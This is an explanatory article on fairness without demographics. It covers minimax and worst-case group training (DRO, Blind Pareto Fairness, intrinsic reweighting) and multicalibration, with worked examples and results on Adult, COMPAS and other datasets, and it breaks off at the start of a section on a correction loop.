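# Protecting unknown groups by training and auditing models against worst-case group membership

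## The problem: protecting groups that nobody has recorded

Fairness without demographics is a branch of machine-learning research that studies how to make prediction models serve every group of people acceptably when the data do not show who belongs to which group. A prediction model uses recorded facts about a person, such as income, postcode and payment history, to estimate an outcome, such as whether the person will repay a loan. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models. A model that is accurate overall can still make many more mistakes about one ethnic group than about another.

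Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race and sex, on which unequal treatment is unlawful or unwanted. An analyst can compare error rates between groups only if the data include the protected attribute, and most of the standard repairs also require it. One response is to search, within limits, for the group membership that makes the model look worst, and then train the model to do better for that group. Below, x stands for a person's recorded features, y for the outcome, a for the unrecorded protected attribute and h for the model.

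### How an average hides a group

If a model errs on 5% of a majority of 900 people and 40% of a minority of 100, it makes 45 errors in the majority and 40 in the minority. Its average error rate across all 1,000 people is 8.5%. Someone who sees only that average knows the model is right more than 90% of the time, but can't tell that it is wrong for 40% of the minority.

Suppose a second model errs on 8% of the majority and 20% of the minority. It halves the minority's error rate and raises the majority's by three percentage points. But it makes 92 errors in total, more than the first model, so ordinary training, which minimizes errors over everyone, would produce the first model instead. One percentage point of error for the majority adds as much to the average as nine points for the minority.

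Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern representation disparity, citing speech recognisers that fail on minority accents. The disparity can also grow as a model is retrained. In their simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. After 500 rounds of retraining, almost no data came from one of the groups.

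Wrongly recorded outcomes can also cause a model to discriminate against a group, and may matter more than the group's small numbers in the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed members of disadvantaged groups from the training data, in some runs all of them, and tested the models on unaltered data. Discrimination rose less than they had expected from the literature. It rose more when outcomes were wrongly recorded against the group, especially when other features revealed who belonged to it. A method that scores a model against recorded outcomes cannot detect harm that is already in those outcomes.

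### Why the attribute is missing, and why deleting it does not help

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US lenders are not allowed to collect race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, while health plans lack it because collection is expensive and patients fear discrimination. Privacy law also restricts collection, and people decline to answer. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite a figure that 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Other groups go unrecorded because nobody thought of them. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) argue in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* that a method built around groups chosen in advance cannot anticipate which groups will be at risk later.

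A lender that never holds the attribute can still end up using it, because other features carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples, and adds that a feature that looks harmless on average can still reveal people's group membership. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Its overall correlation with the group is weak, but a flexible model can single out exactly those few people.

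Removing every trace of the attribute from the model's internal representation of people does not solve the problem either. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that full removal conflicts with most common fairness criteria whenever the attribute and the outcome are related. It recommends keeping the minimum demographic information needed for accurate and fair prediction, which may be more than none.

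### Loss, group loss and minimax fairness

The loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is for a person whose outcome turned out to be y. It can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, or it can grow smoothly as the predicted probability moves away from the truth. The average loss L(h) is the mean over everybody, and the group loss L_k(h) is the mean over the members of group k. If K groups do not overlap and group k has population share p_k, then

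L(h) = p_1 L_1(h) + … + p_K L_K(h).

Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the h with the smallest L(h). Minimax fairness is a different aim:

minimise over h the largest of L_1(h), …, L_K(h).

In the worked example, average-loss training selects the first model, while the minimax aim selects the second because its worst-group loss is 20%, compared with 40% for the first. This aim follows the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off group fares under them.

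Minimax fairness minimizes the worst-group loss, whereas much earlier work tried to equalize losses across groups. A known defect of equalizing is that a model can do it by getting worse for the groups it used to serve well. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that no group has a lower loss under an equal-loss model than under the minimax model. If a model gives every group the same loss c, its worst-group loss is c. The minimax model's worst-group loss is then at most c, so every group's loss under it is at most c. With only two groups, the minimax and equal-loss aims often lead to the same model.

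The difference can be large. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, predicted reoffending from COMPAS data, which are arrest records from Florida, with groups defined by race and by sex. With minimax training, the worst group's error was about 0.325 and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. When errors were required to be equal, every group's error was between 0.38 and 0.39. These errors were measured on the training data, so they show what kind of model each aim leads to but are weaker evidence about errors on new cases.

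*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) tested a gap-closing method on held-out data, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the worst group's AUC from 0.867 to 0.835 on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, and from 0.674 to 0.645 on COMPAS, but raised it from 0.790 to 0.805 on law-school admissions.

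Minimax fairness can make some groups worse off. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that any model whose group losses differ from those of the average-loss minimiser is worse for at least one group. (Otherwise it would be better for some groups and worse for none, so its average loss would be below the minimum, which is impossible.) In the worked example, the majority has 27 more errors and the minority has 20 fewer, and whether to accept that trade is a policy question.

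Losses may also not be comparable across groups. Suppose no model could bring the minority's error below 38%, because the recorded features contain so little information about its members. The worst-group loss then stays high, and training increases other groups' errors for very small gains in the minority's. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proposes comparing each group's gain with the largest gain it could make. By this measure, a group whose error falls from 40% to an attainable best of 38% has made its full possible gain, while a group whose error falls from 20% to 15%, when 5% was attainable, has made a third of its possible gain. The measure requires an estimate of the lowest attainable error for each group, which is hard to get without group records.

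### The game between learner and adversary

Minimax training is a zero-sum game between a learner and an adversary. The learner, which is the model or the procedure that trains it, lowers the loss. The adversary is a second procedure that raises the learner's loss by choosing which group's loss counts. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) set up an early game of this kind between a learner and an auditor that picks a subgroup.

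When the groups are on record, the adversary chooses weights λ_k that are zero or more and add up to 1, and the game is

min over h, max over λ, of λ_1 L_1(h) + … + λ_K L_K(h).

The sum is linear in the weights, so the adversary's best reply is to put all the weight on the worst group, as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) points out. The game therefore has the same solution as the minimax aim. Diana and colleagues solve it in rounds. In each round the learner fits a model to the weighted data, and the adversary then multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss. The final predictor picks at random among the models from all the rounds. After ln K / (2ε²) rounds (about 460 for ten groups and ε = 0.05), its worst-group loss is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee assumes that the learner can solve each weighted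 problem exactly. It can for linear regression, but for classification errors the method is only a heuristic.

When the groups are not on record, the adversary has to choose the membership itself. Let g(x, y), a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of people with features x and outcome y whom the adversary places in the disadvantaged group. The loss of this candidate group is

L_g(h) = E[g(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y)] / E[g(x, y)],

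where E is the average over the population, and the general game is

min over h, max over g in G, of L_g(h).

G is the set of memberships that the limits allow. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* requires every group to contain at least a share rho of the population. The paper proves that splitting people into one group and everyone else gives the same best achievable worst-group loss as splitting them into more groups, as long as rho is small enough for all the groups to fit.

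The worst-case loss depends on which groups G allows. With no limits, the adversary in the worked example picks the 85 people whom the model misjudged and reports a group loss of 100%. If a group must contain at least 100 people, the adversary adds 15 correctly judged people and reports 85%. Both figures overstate the real minority's error, which is 40%. Some limit is unavoidable in any case. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with finite data and no further assumptions, no learning procedure can guarantee small disparities between groups, even where a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists.

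### Finding a group without knowing its members

A sensible limit separates a real pattern from unrelated mistakes. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of orange and green points. The model has to predict each point's label, plus or minus, from its position on the page. The colour is the protected attribute, which the trainer cannot see. A simple boundary would separate plus from minus well within either colour, but a model trained on all the points together makes more errors on the green ones.

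Colour is correlated with height on the page, so the errors cluster near the bottom, among points labelled plus. A rule such as "low on the page and labelled plus" picks out that region without mentioning colour, and training can then give those points more weight. If the errors had come from random mistakes in the labels, they would be scattered over the page and no simple rule would pick them out. The method depends on the same correlations that make deleting the attribute useless. The authors say they can promise nothing if neither x nor y carries any information about the group.

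The region may include some orange points and miss many green ones, so it is not the same as the green group. The adversary never has access to the group labels.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls a group computationally identifiable, relative to a chosen class of functions, if some function in the class outputs 1 for every member and 0 for everyone else. The class could be, for example, all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees, and a group can be identifiable for one class but not for another. In that paper, the functions use only a person's recorded data. Lahoti and colleagues also let the function use the outcome y.

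Kallus and colleagues call a quantity statistically identifiable if the distribution of the available data determines it uniquely. Suppose a lender's file contains decisions and ZIP codes but not race, and a census file contains race and ZIP codes but not decisions. In one ZIP code, half the applicants belong to a protected group, and the lender approves half of all applicants. These data are consistent with the lender approving every member of the group and nobody else, or rejecting every member and approving everyone else. The group's approval rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

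A richer class of functions or a faster computer can make more groups computationally identifiable. Neither helps with the lender's files, which require different data or an extra assumption. An auditor may therefore be able to find and repair a badly served region but still not be able to state the error rate of any ethnic group.

### Three limits on the adversary

If the adversary sees only x, anyone could compute its groups for a new applicant. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* notes that, for common losses, the best prediction at a given x depends only on the probability of y at that x, which sorting people by x does not change. A perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would therefore already serve all such groups as well as it could. Real models fall short of that, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues built multicalibration, a standard of accuracy for many overlapping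 groups at once, for this situation.

An adversary that uses both the features x and the outcome y can also represent groups whose outcomes differ although their recorded features match. However, it cannot distinguish a wrongly recorded outcome from a model error. Because y is unknown when the decision is made, the adversary can assign past cases to groups for training or an audit, but it cannot do this for new applicants.

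Sometimes a noisy version of the attribute *a* is available, for example from a classifier that predicts sex from a photograph, or from unreliable self-reports. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) treats this case separately from the case of a missing attribute. The adversary can then be restricted to memberships consistent with the noisy values and their likely error rate, which is usually a much smaller set.

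The size floor, rho, is the smallest population share that a candidate group may have, which is easy to explain to a regulator or a manager. A lower floor protects smaller groups, but if it is too low, the model with the best worst-case performance is an uninformative guess. Small groups are also hard to measure. If a group has an error rate of 40%, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way with 100 people and nearly twenty with 25.

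The remaining limit is on how complex a rule the adversary may use to define a group. Allowing more complex rules protects more groups, but it also makes it easier to fit a rule around a handful of odd cases. On small research datasets, Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary, the simplest they could use, but larger datasets may support more complex rules.

The limits determine which groups the result can protect, so they should be settled before training. The next step is to train a model against the adversary, or to correct an existing model wherever the adversary finds errors. After that, the developers test whether the groups of concern, such as women or members of an ethnic minority, can be found in the data under the chosen limits. If they cannot, a low worst-case loss is little evidence that the model works well for them, and the limits should be reconsidered.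 The last step is to measure how well the model works for those groups, which normally requires knowing the attribute for at least some people. Lahoti and colleagues could do this because their research datasets included race and sex, which they withheld from training and used only for scoring. They list the lack of such records in real applications as a limitation of their method and others like it.

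## Protecting every group above a chosen size

The simplest adversary can choose any group whose share of the population is at least the size floor rho. To find the group with the highest mean loss, it sorts everyone by loss and adds people, starting with the highest loss, until the group reaches that share. If the model does tolerably well on average for these people, it does at least as well on average for every other group that meets the floor, including groups that nobody has thought of.

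Statisticians call this mean the conditional value at risk. *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (2023), which uses it to train deepfake detectors, explains that if rho is 1, the only group is the whole population, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary average. As rho approaches 0, the model has to do well even for extremely rare groups.

The worst case is a safe upper bound, but it can be far higher than the loss of any real group, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people.

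### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Hashimoto and colleagues pursued the same aim through distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst distribution within a set around the observed one. An alternative distribution multiplies each person's weight by a factor w, which averages 1 over the population. The chi-squared divergence, E[(w − 1)²], measures how far the alternative is from the observed distribution. The set contains every alternative with a divergence of at most r, the radius. The DRO loss is the highest mean loss under any distribution in the set.

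Choosing a group is a special case of choosing a distribution. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, w is 10 for members and 0 for everyone else. For any group of share rho or more, w is at most 1/rho, so the divergence is at most (1/rho − 1)² if rho is at most a half. Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius to this value, so the set contains every group of this size and the DRO loss is at least as high as each of these groups' losses.

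This radius is larger than it needs to be. For rho = 0.1 the formula gives 81, but the group just described has a divergence of only 9. The squared difference is (10 − 1)² = 81 for a tenth of the population and (0 − 1)² = 1 for everyone else, which averages to 8.1 + 0.9 = 9. In general, a group of share s has a divergence of 1/s − 1, so a radius of 1/rho − 1 would give the same guarantee. A radius of 81 includes groups as small as 1.2% of the population, so a developer who enters 10% in the formula trains against a much harsher adversary than intended.

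A direct search over all the distributions in the set would be slow. The DRO loss has an equivalent form, called its dual, that uses only averages over the observed data:

minimum over η of C × √E[max(ℓ(h(x), y) − η, 0)²] + η,

where C = √(2(1/rho − 1)² + 1). The number η is a loss threshold. People whose loss is below it add nothing to the average, and people above it add the square of the excess. With a threshold of 1, someone with a loss of 1.1 adds 0.01 and someone with a loss of 2 adds 1, which is a hundred times as much.

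The developer picks a value of η, trains the model to minimise the mean squared excess, and repeats this with other values. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, a binary search finds the best η. This requires only a small change to ordinary training code. A poor choice of η loosens the upper bound on the worst-group loss, but the bound remains valid.

The bound is close to the true worst-group loss when losses vary mainly between groups rather than within them. It is loose when a group with low average loss contains a tail of share rho with high losses, because training then concentrates on that tail. If the loss only counts errors, the worst-case distribution may consist entirely of misclassified people, regardless of their group.

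### Groups that shrink between rounds of training

Hashimoto and colleagues developed their method for services whose users can leave. In their model, a group that has n_k users in one round has

n_k × ν(L_k) + b_k

users in the next, where b_k is the number of new arrivals and ν(L_k) is the fraction of existing users who stay, which falls as the group's loss L_k rises. A badly served group loses users and so supplies less training data. Average-loss training then gives it less weight, and its loss rises again.

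This can happen even when the groups start out equal. Suppose a model has to give everyone the same number, and half the users want −1 while the other half want 1. The fair answer is 0. If the loss is the distance from the number each user wants, average-loss training picks the median, and one extra user in either group moves the answer all the way to that group's number. If the loss is the squared distance, training picks the mean, which moves more gradually. Hashimoto and colleagues show that a small imbalance still grows when a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay, and that the only resting points besides 0 are the two groups' own means.

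DRO can stop the spiral. Suppose every group starts with more than a fraction rho of the users and supplies more than a fraction rho of the new arrivals. If training keeps the worst-case loss below a limit that depends on how readily users leave, every group will still have more than a fraction rho of the users in the next round, so the guarantee applies again. The authors acknowledge that the limit is hard to check in practice because a service rarely knows how its users respond to errors.

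In most runs of their simulation, average-loss training rapidly lost accuracy on one group after round 300. DRO with rho = 0.2 kept the accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority made up only 1% of users, its accuracy stayed at 75%, although a floor of 0.2 provides no guarantee for a group that small.

The authors also tested text autocompletion with people. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. Five used average-loss training and five used DRO, and the share of African-American English in the training text ranged from 10% to 90%. The authors then asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype ten tweets each with the help of one of the ten systems. Fifty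 workers tried each combination of system and dialect. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

The researchers used these answers to calculate how each group of users would grow or shrink over time, because a live experiment would have cost too much. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight decreases for the majority.

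The result is encouraging but indirect, because the workers typed assigned text and did not need to speak the dialect. The experiment therefore measures how well the systems handle two kinds of text. With 50 workers in each combination, a retention rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about six percentage points. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, which the training loss did not take into account.

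Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with high losses may not belong to the groups known to suffer from historical bias. They also note that it conflicts with classical robust statistics, which discards outliers. DRO gives outliers more weight, and someone who deliberately submits bad data can create a high-loss group that looks just like a minority.

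### Blind Pareto Fairness

In DRO, people below the loss threshold have no influence on training, so the model may serve them worse than it has to. Blind Pareto Fairness, which Martinez and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the minimum group size but also requires the model to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model lowers the loss of either the worst group or the remaining population without raising the loss of the other.

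The method considers only these two groups, even though a population may contain many, because the adversary's score is the loss of the single worst group. The adversary maximizes that score by filling one group with the highest-loss people, and how it divides everyone else doesn't matter. That group should be exactly the minimum size, rho, because adding people with lower losses would reduce its loss.

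The algorithm gives each person i a weight a_i between a small number ε and 1, which is the degree to which the adversary places that person in the worst group. The weights must average rho. With n people, the learner's loss is

(a_1 ℓ_1 + … + a_n ℓ_n) / (n × rho).

All weights start at rho, and the learner trains a first model. The adversary then increases each person's weight by an amount proportional to that person's loss. This is gradient ascent, because the derivative of the total loss with respect to person i's weight, a_i, is proportional to person i's loss. The new weights usually violate the constraints, so the adversary projects them to the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints. The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight, then sets any weight below ε to ε and any weight above 1 to 1. The learner retrains on the new weights, and the process repeats.

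If five people have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and rho is 0.4, each weight starts at 0.4. If the adversary adds half of each loss, the weights become 0.45, 0.45, 0.50, 0.85 and 1.15, which add up to 3.4 instead of the required 2. Subtracting 0.28 from each gives 0.17, 0.17, 0.22, 0.57 and 0.87. If the losses did not change, a second round would give 0.025, 0.025, 0.125, 0.825 and 1, and the two worst-served people would have more than 90% of the total weight. In a real run, the learner retrains between rounds, so those two people's losses fall and other people's may rise.

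The lower limit ε enforces the Pareto condition. Suppose two models give the worst group the same loss of 0.6, but one gives everyone else a loss of 0.2 and the other 0.3. If the adversary puts no weight on everyone else, the two models have the same weighted loss. If everyone has a weight of at least 0.01, the value of ε that Martinez and colleagues used, the model with 0.2 has the lower weighted loss and is chosen. A higher ε gives more protection to people outside the worst group. The proof requires a loss that is bounded and strictly convex in the prediction.

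As the number of rounds grows, the worst-case loss provably approaches the best achievable value, to within an error that depends on how accurately the learner solves each training problem. The proof covers a predictor that picks at random among the models from all the rounds. In practice, the implementation keeps only the last model and passes through the data once between weight updates instead of retraining fully.

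In the preprint's experiments, DRO and Blind Pareto Fairness reached similar worst-group losses. The benefit for people outside the worst group varied by dataset. On law-school data, the two methods had almost identical accuracies in every group by race and sex once the minimum group size, rho, was 0.25 or more.

### The critical size

At or below a certain value of rho, the critical size, the best worst-case model gives every outcome the same probability for every person. Martinez and colleagues prove this for two common losses. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and the Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. In both cases the critical size equals

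|Y| × E[min over y of p(y|x)],

where |Y| is the number of possible outcomes and p(y|x) is the share of people with features x who have outcome y.

A model that gives all outcomes equal probability has the same loss for everyone, so no choice of group can raise its worst-case loss. With cross-entropy, that loss is log |Y|, or about 0.693 for two outcomes. The adversary can force every other model to at least this loss if it can assemble a group in which all outcomes are equally common at every x. In such a group, the features carry no information about the outcome, so equal probabilities are the best possible prediction.

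To make this group as large as possible, the adversary takes everyone at x who has the rarest outcome there, plus the same number of people with each of the other outcomes. These people make up a share |Y| × min p(y|x) of everyone at x, and the average of this share over all x is the critical size. The adversary can form a smaller group with equally common outcomes by taking the same fraction of the people with each outcome, so the result also holds for every smaller minimum group size.

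Suppose that, in a population of 1,000 people, 10% of those at every value of x have the untypical outcome. The adversary takes those 100 people and pairs each with someone who has the same x but the typical outcome. In the resulting group of 200, half the people at every x have each outcome, so x does not help predict y. The group is 20% of the population, which matches the formula's 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

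An ordinary model gives the typical outcome a probability of 90%. Its average cross-entropy is 0.325, but in the group of 200 it is 1.204, much worse than the 0.693 of a coin toss. With a floor of 0.5, the worst group contains the 100 untypical people and 400 typical ones, and the best response is to give the typical outcome a probability of 80%. That probability falls to 60% at a floor of 0.25 and to 50% at 0.2 or below. The average loss over the whole population rises from 0.325 to 0.362 at a floor of 0.5, 0.551 at 0.25, and 0.693 at 0.2 or below. Lowering the floor makes the model less confident, but at any floor above 0.2 it still favors the typical outcome, so someone who acts on the likelier outcome is still right 90% of the time.

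For a yes-or-no outcome, the smaller of the two outcome probabilities, averaged over people, is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach with the recorded features. The critical size is twice that rate, so doubling the error rate of any existing classifier gives an upper estimate. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a minimax classifier, trained with the recorded protected attributes, that was right for 85.3% of people in the Adult income data. Its error rate of 14.7% gives an upper estimate of about 29%. To reduce the critical size to 2%, a developer would need features good enough to predict the outcome with an error rate of 1%.

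Collecting more records of the same kind cannot lower the critical size, though using different features can. More records do help against overfitting. The derivation assumes that p(y|x) is known, but a flexible model trained on finite data can memorise the untypical cases, so it appears to serve every small group well during training and may later do worse than random guessing for some of them. Martinez and colleagues show that their bound on the gap between training loss and true loss weakens as rho falls, because one person's weight in the average can be up to 1/rho times the normal weight.

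### What the guarantee is worth for recorded minorities

On Adult, a dataset that records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, Martinez and colleagues found a critical size near 0.3. The racial minorities in the data are much smaller: 9.6% of people are Black, 2.9% are Asian or Pacific Islander and 1.8% are listed as "other". If the minimum group size is low enough to include any of these groups, the best worst-case model predicts a 50% chance of a high income for everyone. This guarantees that no group has a mean loss above 0.693, but the same guarantee can be met without any training data.

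A floor above 0.3 produces an informative model, but then only a weaker version of the guarantee covers these groups. A group whose share s is smaller than the floor rho can have a mean loss of at most rho/s times the worst-case loss, because at the extreme its members account for all of the loss in the adversary's group. With a floor of 0.45, the factor is 4.7 for Black people and 25 for "other".

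The preprint and the published paper report the accuracies by race differently. The preprint gives figures for floors of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4. The published paper gives lower figures for 0.15 and lists the preprint's figures for 0.25 and 0.4 under floors of 0.35 and 0.45. The published labels fit the theory better, because a floor of 0.25 is below the critical size and should give accuracies close to 50%. The last row of the table follows from the share of each group recorded as earning $50,000 or less.

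| Blind Pareto Fairness on Adult | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 85.6% | 9.6% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy, rho = 0.15 (preprint) | 62.3% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, rho = 0.15 (published) | 52.3% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy, rho = 0.25 (preprint) or 0.35 (published) | 65.0% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy, rho = 0.4 (preprint) or 0.45 (published) | 80.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 86.9% |
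| Always guessing a low income | about 75% | about 89% | about 72% | about 83% |

At the middle floor, the model is less accurate for every group than a rule that always guesses a low income. At the highest floor, it beats that rule for three groups but not for Black people. Accuracy is highest for Black people, at 88%, mostly because the data record few of them as high earners. Part of the shortfall against the rule arises because Martinez and colleagues compute error rates by drawing each answer at random from the model's predicted probabilities, so an unsure model scores poorly even if it favors the correct answer. DRO had accuracies of 57% to 60% at the middle floor and the same accuracies as Blind Pareto Fairness at the highest.

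At a floor of 0.15, the adversary's worst group was 89% white and less than 6% Black, because high earners in Adult are disproportionately white. High earners make up 24% of the data but 51% of that group, as the theory predicts, and 39% of the worst group at the highest floor. An adversary limited only by group size selects people with atypical outcomes, and on these data that directed the extra training effort away from Black people.

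Noisier outcomes raise the critical size. In tests by Li and colleagues, no method predicted reoffending correctly for more than 66.4% of people in the COMPAS data. Doubling the corresponding error rate of 33.6% gives a critical size of up to 67%, which is more than the 51.8% share of African Americans, the largest racial group in the data. In the preprint by Martinez and colleagues, Blind Pareto Fairness was between 53% and 55% accurate on COMPAS for every racial group, and its accuracy was the same at all three floors.

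### The price of not knowing the groups

If a developer knew the groups, minimax training could concentrate on them alone. Martinez and colleagues limit how much is lost by guarding against every possible group instead. Let the floor equal the share of the smallest known group. Then

(worst known group's loss under the blind model) − (best achievable worst-group loss with known groups) ≤ R* − R_avg,

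where R* is the worst-case loss of the blind model and R_avg is the lowest achievable average loss.

The known groups are among those the adversary could have chosen, so none of them has a loss above R* under the blind model. Any model's worst-group loss is at least its average loss, so even a developer who knows the groups cannot get it below R_avg. Subtracting R_avg from R* gives the bound.

In the example with 10% untypical outcomes, the penalty for protecting every group above the chosen size is at most 0.500 − 0.325 = 0.175 if the smallest known group is half the population, and at most 0.368 if it is a fifth or less. The actual penalty may be much lower, and it is zero if the known group is the worst one. A developer can estimate both terms of the bound from data without group labels before deciding whether to collect the attribute.

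The same calculations can help to choose the floor. Because R* never rises as rho increases, a policymaker with a maximum acceptable loss in mind, but no particular group size, can look for the smallest rho at which the model meets that limit. At any lower floor, every model would exceed the limit for some group. A model trained for one floor also performs worse than necessary at others, so setting the floor very low just to be safe is a mistake.

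### Making the worst case less pessimistic

The methods so far give more weight to people with higher losses. Li and colleagues argue that a high loss doesn't always mean a person's data can help improve the model. The gradient of a person's loss shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce that loss. If the gradient is zero, giving that person extra weight has no effect.

Intrinsic reweighting first finds the share rho of people with the highest losses and computes their average gradient. It then weights each person by how closely their gradient matches that average, and sets the weight to zero if the two point in opposite directions. Someone with a low loss can get a high weight if learning from that person would also help the high-loss group. A variant removes people as outliers if their gradients are unlike anyone else's.

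Li and colleagues set rho to the share of the smallest group by two recorded attributes: race and sex for three of the datasets, and sex and youth for CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from photographs of faces. They withheld the group labels from training, except in minimax training with known groups, and used them to find the accuracy of the worst group:

| Method | Adult (rho = 4.8%) | Law school (2.7%) | COMPAS (9.5%) | CelebA (7.2%) |
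|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 69.7% | 56.1% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| Conditional value at risk | 69.9% | 57.1% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 76.9% | 75.9% | 56.4% | 90.3% |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 79.8% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 91.1% |
| Minimax training with known groups | 81.2% | 78.7% | 63.9% | 91.6% |

Intrinsic reweighting performed almost as well as the method given group membership, and slightly better on COMPAS. In nearly every comparison, it also put more of the real worst group among its most heavily weighted people than Blind Pareto Fairness did. DRO's poor results are consistent with its oversized radius, which is largest when rho is small.

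These results seem to contradict the near-random accuracies that Martinez and colleagues found on Adult at a floor three times as high. At least part of the difference comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the model gives the true outcome more than half the probability, so 51% counts the same as 99%. The floors for Adult and COMPAS are also far below the critical size, and below that size an exact solution would be uninformative. The successful methods probably do well because they stop short of the worst-case optimum. If so, the guarantee for every group above the floor does not explain their success. The comparison also leaves out average-loss training, so it does not show how much any of the methods improves on it.

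Li and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the size of a group without learning who belongs to it. Each participant tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second toss decides the answer. If a share β of participants say they belong to the group, its true share is about 2β − 1/2. For example, if 40% say they belong, the group makes up about 30% of participants. No single answer reveals much about the person who gave it. The method needs many participants to measure small groups. With 10,000 answers, the estimate for a group that makes up 2% of participants would be uncertain by about 1.7 percentage points either way. The developer must also know which group to ask about.

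Other methods don't set a minimum group size. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) searches the models with the best average loss for the one whose losses vary least from person to person. If everyone's loss is similar, no group's can be much higher than average. The method also limits the influence of outliers. Training takes about twice as long as training for average loss. The method works best when the outcome is a number. The paper acknowledges that for accuracy in classification, a developer may still need strong prior knowledge about the groups. The approach gives up little average performance, but it can't help a group whose loss falls only if the average rises.

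*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* learns a rule that divides the population into groups and, at the same time, a separate classifier for each group. A single model has to compromise between groups whose outcomes follow different patterns. Separate classifiers avoid this compromise if the recorded features are enough to sort people into the right group.

Wang and colleagues report that improving worst-case performance also narrowed the gaps in loss between groups in some experiments but not in others.

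More recent work changes the set of worst cases. In *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the pessimism to methods that reweight the training data without explicitly limiting how far the worst case may depart from it, and they set such a limit. Chakrabarti's *SURE* (2023) instead searches for zones of the feature space where the risk of unfair classification is statistically significant, changes the weights in the loss function and repeats the search. The size-limited adversary needs only scattered atypical outcomes, which do not form such a zone.

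## Finding and correcting errors in groups that the inputs describe

A stricter limit than a minimum group size is to require the adversary to define its group using only the recorded features x, with a rule from a class G that the developer chooses in advance. G might contain every combination of four features, such as "under 30, renting, self-employed and new to the area", or every small decision tree. This prevents the adversary from picking people just because the model misjudged them. If it finds a badly served group, the developer can use the same rule to identify new applicants who belong to that group and correct their predictions directly.

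### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let h(x) be the model's predicted probability that y = 1, and let p(x) be the true probability for people with features x. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues begin with a lender whose customers include a poor community in which few people repay. A model that gives every member the same low probability of repaying can match the community's average repayment rate and still lead the lender to reject the members who would have repaid.

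They define two standards. The weaker one, which later work calls multiaccuracy, requires for every group g in G that

|E[h(x) − p(x) | x in g]| ≤ α.

With a tolerance α of 0.05, the average prediction in each group must be within five percentage points of the group's true rate. A model can meet this requirement and still treat members of a group arbitrarily. If every member has a 50% chance of repaying, the model can predict 100% for half of them and 0% for the other half, and the average is still correct.

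Multicalibration rules this out by checking each prediction level separately. For every group g in G and every predicted value v, it requires

|v − E[p(x) | x in g and h(x) = v]| ≤ α.

If the model predicts 70% for some members of a group, the true rate among those members must be between 65% and 75%. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because nobody can measure the true rate for a prediction that only a few members receive.

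How much this protects people depends on which groups G contains. Suppose half the members of the community are certain to repay and the other half are certain not to. A prediction of 50% for every member is perfectly calibrated for the community. If G also contains a rule that picks out the half that will repay, the model has to give the two halves different predictions.

### The correction loop

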